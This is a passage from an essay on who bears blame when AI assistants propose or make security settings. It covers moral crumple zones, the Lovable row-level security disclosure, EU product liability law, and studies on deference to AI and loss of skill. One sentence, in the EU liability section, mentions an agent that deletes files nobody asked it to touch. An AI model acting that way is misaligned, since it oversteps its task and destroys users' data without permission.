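*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different injustice, in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room and managers had put off repairs. A user is similarly badly informed when a request names a storage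 rule but leaves out who will be able to open the files.

Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the safety features Volvo had built into the car were off whenever Uber's system was driving. But the driver may have been watching a television show. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

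Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer did get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses because of its software. Investigators had spent months on the accidents by the time the press reported them. Elish suggests that misplaced blame is most likely straight after a well-publicised accident. Her subject is public perception rather than legal liability, and a handful of famous accidents can't show how often blame is misplaced. But her explanation fits the clinic, where anyone investigating would find the owner's click in a log on the first day, while the assistant's maker probably has the evidence of how often it opens other people's storage.

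### The Lovable disclosure

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of the AI coding company Replit, examined Linkable, a website that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal pages. Linkable was built with Lovable, a competing tool that creates apps from plain-language descriptions. Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users by altering a request that the page sent to its database.

Apps made with Lovable often store their data with an outside service called Supabase, and a visitor's browser queries the database directly. The browser's key is public by design, so row-level security rules have to protect the data by limiting which rows of a table each visitor can read or change, and Linkable lacked adequate rules.

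Palmer and a colleague then ran a script on the homepages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It repeated each page's database requests but asked for all the data. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports inadequate rules in 170 projects, or 10.3%, with 303 exposed endpoints (the addresses an app sends its requests to). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. The script checked only homepages and did not log in, so it may have missed many exposures. It may also have counted some tables that were meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't say how many projects exposed sensitive data.

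According to Palmer, Lovable confirmed that it had received the report but never replied to its substance. In April it released a security scanner that checked whether an app had any access rule, but not whether the rule was right. A month later, Palmer could still add a record to Linkable that falsely showed a payment. At the end of May, Palmer published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

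Lovable disputes the entry. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a Spanish government institute's copy of the record, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and includes the company's objection that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Palmer answers that tools like Lovable should be secure by default and should not shift the whole burden to users, many of whom don't understand row-level security. Palmer also notified the two companies that the rules could be lax unless the user had asked for them.

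Palmer worked for a competitor and had an interest in the story, but an engineer at another company, Palantir, independently found the same weakness. Lovable also has a point, because only an app's owner knows that a list of concerts should be public and a list of ticket buyers should not, and the owner may well have accepted a duty to protect the buyers.

But Lovable had a duty too, because its tool wrote the apps. The objection is also weaker for Linkable, because Palmer says a Lovable employee maintained that site. Lovable's own showcase site lacked proper rules too. If the company's staff got this wrong, we can hardly expect better from customers who use the tool because they can't program. Lovable could have made its tool deny every request until somebody wrote a rule. Some apps would then have failed to load their data, and their owners would have noticed.

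### Contracts and official guidance

Lovable's position resembles the shared responsibility model that cloud providers use. In AWS's version, the company is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes its buildings, machines and storage software. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes deciding who can open a storage bucket. This division mostly follows what each side controls and knows. AWS, for example, cannot tell whether a photo shows a patient or a waiting room.

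However, the model has only two parties, the provider and the customer. If an assistant changes a storage bucket with the owner's permissions, the provider treats the change as the customer's. This division is least helpful when the provider also supplies the assistant, as Microsoft does with Azure Copilot, because the provider then proposes settings for which the customer remains responsible.

In 2023, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners published secure-by-design guidance that asks software makers to take more responsibility for their customers' security. Many vendors publish hardening guides, which tell customers how to make a product safe. CISA would prefer products that are safe by default, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting. An assistant could quote the relevant line of such a guide when it asks for approval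 to change a setting. But the guidance is voluntary, and CISA can't fine a company that ignores it.

Assistants' terms of service usually make the user responsible. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 for people outside Europe told users to check the output before relying on it and limited the company's liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. JPMorgan also makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent, which handles money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

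Such terms can settle who pays in a dispute between a maker and its customer, but they don't show who deserves blame or bind the clinic's patients, who never agreed to them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European law will soon limit the effect of such terms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and its definition of a product now includes software. According to a recital, this covers AI systems, however the manufacturer supplies them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The rules apply to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026.

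Suppose the clinic is in the EU and used an assistant released after that date. One patient develops a medically recognised depression after strangers pass the photos around, and sues the assistant's maker. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as its test results. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

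The owner's click would not reduce the maker's liability to the patient, because the owner is a third party. If the owner were the injured person, the owner's own fault could reduce that liability. The maker could not rely on its terms of service either. It could still argue that the assistant wasn't defective because the request for approval clearly described the danger, so the wording of the request would matter much more than the click.

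Most of the patients could not use these rules. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A leak on its own does not count as damage, because copying a photo leaves the original intact. A family may have a claim if an assistant deletes its holiday pictures, but the clinic would have none for its deleted records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and compensates only natural persons. It also excludes purely financial losses, as ActuIA points out, and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

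The patients would probably do better under data protection law, which the directive leaves in place. The clinic decides how it uses their photos, so it owes them compensation unless it can prove that it was not in any way responsible for the exposure. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that people can be compensated for the fear of misuse alone. The clinic would then have to recover the money from the assistant's maker, and the maker's terms might prevent that.

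The directive can also make small firms liable as manufacturers. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds software with Claude Code, warns other small businesses that anyone who offers an app commercially will be liable for the damage it does, even if they were not at fault. Someone who sells an app made with Lovable could therefore count as its manufacturer, which partly supports Lovable's view of its customers' responsibilities. Yet most people whose data such an app leaked would have no claim under the directive.

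Governments have to write the rules into national law by 9 December, and many are late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that three countries had finished, twelve had draft laws and twelve had published no draft. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it.

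The new rules don't cover assistants that were on the market before the deadline. Makers update these assistants so often that courts may have to decide when an updated assistant becomes a new product.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue careless companies, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison suits an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to touch, but it suits the clinic less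 well because the owner had a chance to refuse.

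## Deference and the loss of expertise

Being able to refuse a proposal protects users only if they can tell a bad proposal from a good one. The clinic's owner could not, and accepted the assistant's judgment about storage. Whether that was reasonable depends on how often the assistant is right compared with the owner, and on how years of accepting proposals affect a person's judgment.

### Trust, reliance, delegation and deference

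Trust is the expectation that the assistant will do well. Reliance means letting one's plans depend on it. An employee whose company permits only one assistant may rely on it without trusting it. Delegation means handing over a task or a decision, and someone who delegates may inspect the work afterwards. Deference means adopting another's judgment because it is theirs, without weighing the reasons oneself.

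Suppose an assistant advises a photographer to store the pictures for a website in a data centre in Frankfurt. The photographer might ask why, learn that pages load faster when the files are near the visitors, and agree because most visitors live in Germany. That photographer has trusted the assistant about the facts but made the judgment about the setting. A photographer who says "you know best" has deferred to the assistant. Both end up with the same setting, but if most of the visitors later come from Brazil, only the photographer who asked will know that it should change.

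### When deferring is reasonable

Joseph Raz gave an influential defence of deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a book on political authority. He argues that a person should accept an authority's instructions if they will act better on the reasons they already have by following them than by working things out alone. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that it makes sense to adopt someone else's belief if one has good grounds to think that this leads to the truth more often than judging for oneself. Both philosophers hold that the authority's judgment should then replace one's own reasons, not just be added to them.

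Overruling a more accurate assistant helps only a user who can tell which disagreements are the assistant's mistakes. Suppose there are 100 settings with two possible values each. The assistant picks the right value for 90 of them, the user working alone picks it for 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 settings on average, and the assistant will be right about 27 of those. A user who always defers gets 90 settings right. A user who overrules the assistant in every disagreement gets 70 right, and one who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements gets 80 right on average.

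Whether it is reasonable to defer can vary by subject. By Raz's test, it was reasonable for the clinic's owner to defer about how to write the storage rule but not about who could read the bucket, which the owner was better placed to judge.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that a person who has stopped weighing reasons cannot notice when an authority is badly wrong. If a trusted religious leader says something monstrous, followers who have set their own reasons aside cannot use them to reject it. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers whose opinions are strong evidence to weigh with everything else. In the calculation, a user who defers completely accepts all ten of the assistant's mistakes. A user who overrules only what looks like a glaring error might catch three of them and wrongly reject one good proposal, for a total of 92. The total improves only slightly, but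 one of the three mistakes caught might be the rule that publishes patients' photos.

A defender of deference could reply that people can monitor an authority without weighing its reasons. They can check its track record or the results of following its advice, as in the test with one harmless picture in a logged-out browser. This works when mistakes are visible or when someone thinks to look for them. But a person would have had to know something about file servers to suspect a problem with St. Joseph Health's server.

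Raz's test also compares the assistant's judgment with the user's current judgment. If the user's judgment gets worse, the case for deferring gets stronger, even though the user is less able to catch the assistant's mistakes. A habit of deferring can therefore be bad even if each decision to defer is right.

### The erosion argument

The worry about habit can be set out as an argument:

1. People who let an assistant choose settings get less practice at choosing them.
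2. People need that practice to develop and keep the judgment to recognise a bad setting.
3. People need that judgment to use assistants safely.
4. So letting assistants choose settings erodes the judgment that makes it safe to do so.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made an early form of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers of industrial plants automated the routine work and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when something went wrong. Taking over required more skill than the routine work, but operators now got less practice. Bainbridge also saw that the first operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a similar finding about pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014). Flying skills, especially mental ones such as navigation,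 decline in automated cockpits if pilots rarely practise them.

Several different changes can look like a loss of expertise. An administrator who wrote Apache's access rules by hand for ten years but can no longer do so has lost a skill, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A trainee who has an AI assistant write the rules from the first day never acquires that skill. An administrator who stops writing rules but becomes good at testing who can open a folder has exchanged one skill for another, perhaps a more useful one. To show a loss, researchers have to measure the same people before and after they start using AI. To show that people failed to acquire a skill, researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI.

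The same person can be an expert in one field and a beginner in another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) gives the example of a professional programmer learning an unfamiliar library.

The argument's premises also have exceptions. Without an assistant, the clinic's owner would probably have hired somebody or given up on the gallery, so the owner lost no practice by using one. Safe use requires somebody's judgment, but that person could be whoever wrote an automated check or switched on an organisation-wide block. Most of the experiments test the link between practice and judgment.

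### Three experiments that disagree

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two small tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, Tamkin's employer, so the 17% drop reported in the paper is in percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

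The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors helped them learn. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so years of other coding did not seem to make up for missing practice with Trio.

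Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Some participants worked on problems with GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these and the others solved 74% (d = −0.45). However, the exclusion rules had probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. With better rules in the second experiment, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% (d = −0.20). In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and the others 89% (d = −0.42). Fan's survey of this research gives about −0.42 for the trials as a whole, but that figure comes from the reading experiment alone, the smallest of the three.

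People do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so these results are not evidence of deskilling in the strict sense. In the first and third experiments, people who had had access to the AI also skipped more problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others' average of 56.3% (0.28 standard deviations, though Fan quotes 0.27). A week later they were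 still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), but this difference could more easily be due to chance.

Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain. Students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. But the 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed also found a gain, of 0.19 standard deviations on average.

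### Asking for explanations or for solutions

The experiments differ in what people had to do, what they had to gain from learning, and how they used the AI.

| | Shen and Tamkin | Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write code with a new library | Solve fractions | Learn a topic and write an essay |
| Incentive | Flat fee, with instructions to work fast | Flat fee, whatever the answers | Lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays |
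| Use of the AI | 12 of 24 people leaned on it to write or debug code | 61% of the AI group mainly asked for answers | 9% of users had it do the work, 61% worked with it and 27% did both |
| Unaided score with AI access | 17 points lower | 6 points lower | 7 points higher, then 4 points higher after a week |

Access to AI raised scores in the experiment where the fewest people had it do the work for them, and where participants could earn something by learning. How people used AI within each experiment fits the same explanation. The twelve programmers who relied heavily on the assistant fell into three groups, whose average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Seven others asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65%, almost as high as the programmers without AI, and were no slower. Only two people had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the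 code worked, and they had the highest average, 86%.

In the second fractions experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Among the students, those who had worked with the AI were 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the group without it after a week, and those who had let it do the work were 0.24 behind. Neither difference is statistically reliable, and fewer than ten students had let the AI do all the work.

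In all three experiments, however, participants chose how to use the AI, and better or keener learners may have asked better questions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had the AI available but said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Hardly any of these people had received help, so the gap probably reflects differences between the people themselves. The two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but the pretest had only three easy problems.

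Some researchers have therefore assigned the style of help at random. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards working with the AI rather than handing it the task. In four of them, the steering improved later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations in three and by 0.78 in the other. In one of the four, by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those who used ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and did not measurably lower exam scores.

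The other two experiments suggest that added friction doesn't always help. A tutor designed to guide students step by step taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. Written advice on good use led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Fan also describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students who received only prompts to reflect often didn't act on them.

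Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people put six objects in order from a set of clues. During the middle part of the session, two of the three groups could give up a few points to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged. One of these groups gave up fewer points per request and asked for help about twice as often as the other, though this difference is statistically weak. In the final part, without help, all groups were equally accurate, but the group that had given up fewer points per request took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had help.

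The share of time people spent working alone, before asking or without asking at all, weakly predicted how much they improved, while the number of requests they made did not. People chose both, so working alone may not have caused the improvement. If it did, an assistant could help users learn by asking for their guess before it answers.

### Longer use and experienced people

Hour-long experiments cannot show the effects of years of assistance. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record AI use, so Yao inferred it from practice patterns, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the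 average gain.

The link was weaker, and could have been due to chance, among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI. Among people who joined in the AI era and reached the main student contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended to be in higher-scoring teams. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who had used AI to practise more effectively and kept out those who had used it to avoid practising. But programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, so some of these AI-era contestants may just have been strong programmers.

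School records show how assisted work can hide a decline in learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students' later performance on the easily solved problems fell relative to the others on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. The most likely reason for the rise is that students had the AI answer for them. An employer who judges administrators by the settings they produce with an assistant could likewise miss a decline in their expertise.

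The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison covers 1,443 examinations, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

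However, the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got the AI, so the patients or seasons may have differed. There is some reason to suspect this, because the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, according to The Hospitalist, which is lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Either the AI failed to make up for a real decline in the doctors' attention, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling in its search of the medical literature.

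Longer studies have also found gains. Yao cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on call centre workers who had used an AI assistant. During outages of the assistant, they still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers who had drafted with AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The assistant may have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

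### Work that was out of reach

Many users care about doing things with AI that they could never do alone, a benefit that tests of unaided ability don't measure. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of 331 responses, 45% described familiar work done faster, 36.9% described work that had been beyond the developer's reach or not worth attempting, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. These results are self-reported, about one in eleven developers replied, and the question invited them to name gains.

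The clinic's owner could have given a similar answer, since the gallery worked in the end. People can get something done without being able to judge whether it was done well, and they are worst placed to judge work that was previously beyond them. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. Their survey did not measure how often this happens.

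Some beginners try to avoid the problem by using AI only where they can check the result. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil and found that being able to check the result mattered more to them than deadlines or difficulty. One said they would never use AI for something they had never done, because they could not tell whether the answer was right.

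The rule is cautious, but it would have stopped the clinic's owner from asking for help at all. It is also hard to follow for long. Bastos and Ribeiro observe that learning shallowly with AI makes it harder to develop the judgment that checking requires, which is the erosion argument applied to newcomers. Developers who confidently approve insecure work may also believe they are following the rule.

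### What carries over to settings

None of these studies tested how well people choose settings. The Trio experiment comes closest, because configuring an unfamiliar product also means learning someone else's concepts under time pressure. Its widest gap was in finding errors, which users must do when an assistant proposes a bad setting. The assistant in that experiment was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which don't require them to think about what to ask.

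But programmers who make a mistake with Trio usually see an error message and learn something by fixing the mistake, whereas a bucket that is open to strangers produces no message. If the clinic's owner had experimented by hand, making the bucket public might well have been the first thing that worked, and the owner would have learned that making a bucket public fixes a gallery. Most of the operators Dietrich and colleagues surveyed had made security mistakes before today's assistants existed. Practice with settings builds judgment about safety only if something shows people their mistakes, and a scanner or an assistant could do that better than trial and error.

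How much practice an assistant takes away also varies between users. Trattner recommends comparing people who have used an AI tool both with people who practised without it and with people who did no extra practice. The realistic comparison for the clinic's owner, who changes access to storage once in several years, is with no practice. An assistant that explained its proposal in two sentences would probably leave the owner knowing more than before. A trainee administrator would otherwise have spent months writing access rules, and could learn less from the same two sentences. An experienced administrator has the most skill to lose, but the only direct evidence of such losses here concerns doctors looking for adenomas.

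Most of these experiments also took the AI away for the final test. That is the right test for an outage, when an administrator may have to repair a firewall alone. On an ordinary day, the user will still have the assistant and will have to judge its proposals, often after checking them less because earlier ones were usually right. Someone who has forgotten how to write a bucket policy can still recognise one that gives everyone access.

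A company could test this with its own staff. For several months, one group of administrators would receive finished settings from an assistant. A second group would write down what they would change and who would be affected, and then see the assistant's proposal with comments on their own answer. Some weeks later, both groups would judge proposals for systems they had not seen, including a few that would expose private files, with the assistant available to answer questions. They would then repair a copy of a broken system without the assistant. Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which AI coaching like the second group's, applied to people's attempts at empathetic conversation, improved most of the measured skills by nearly one standard deviation.
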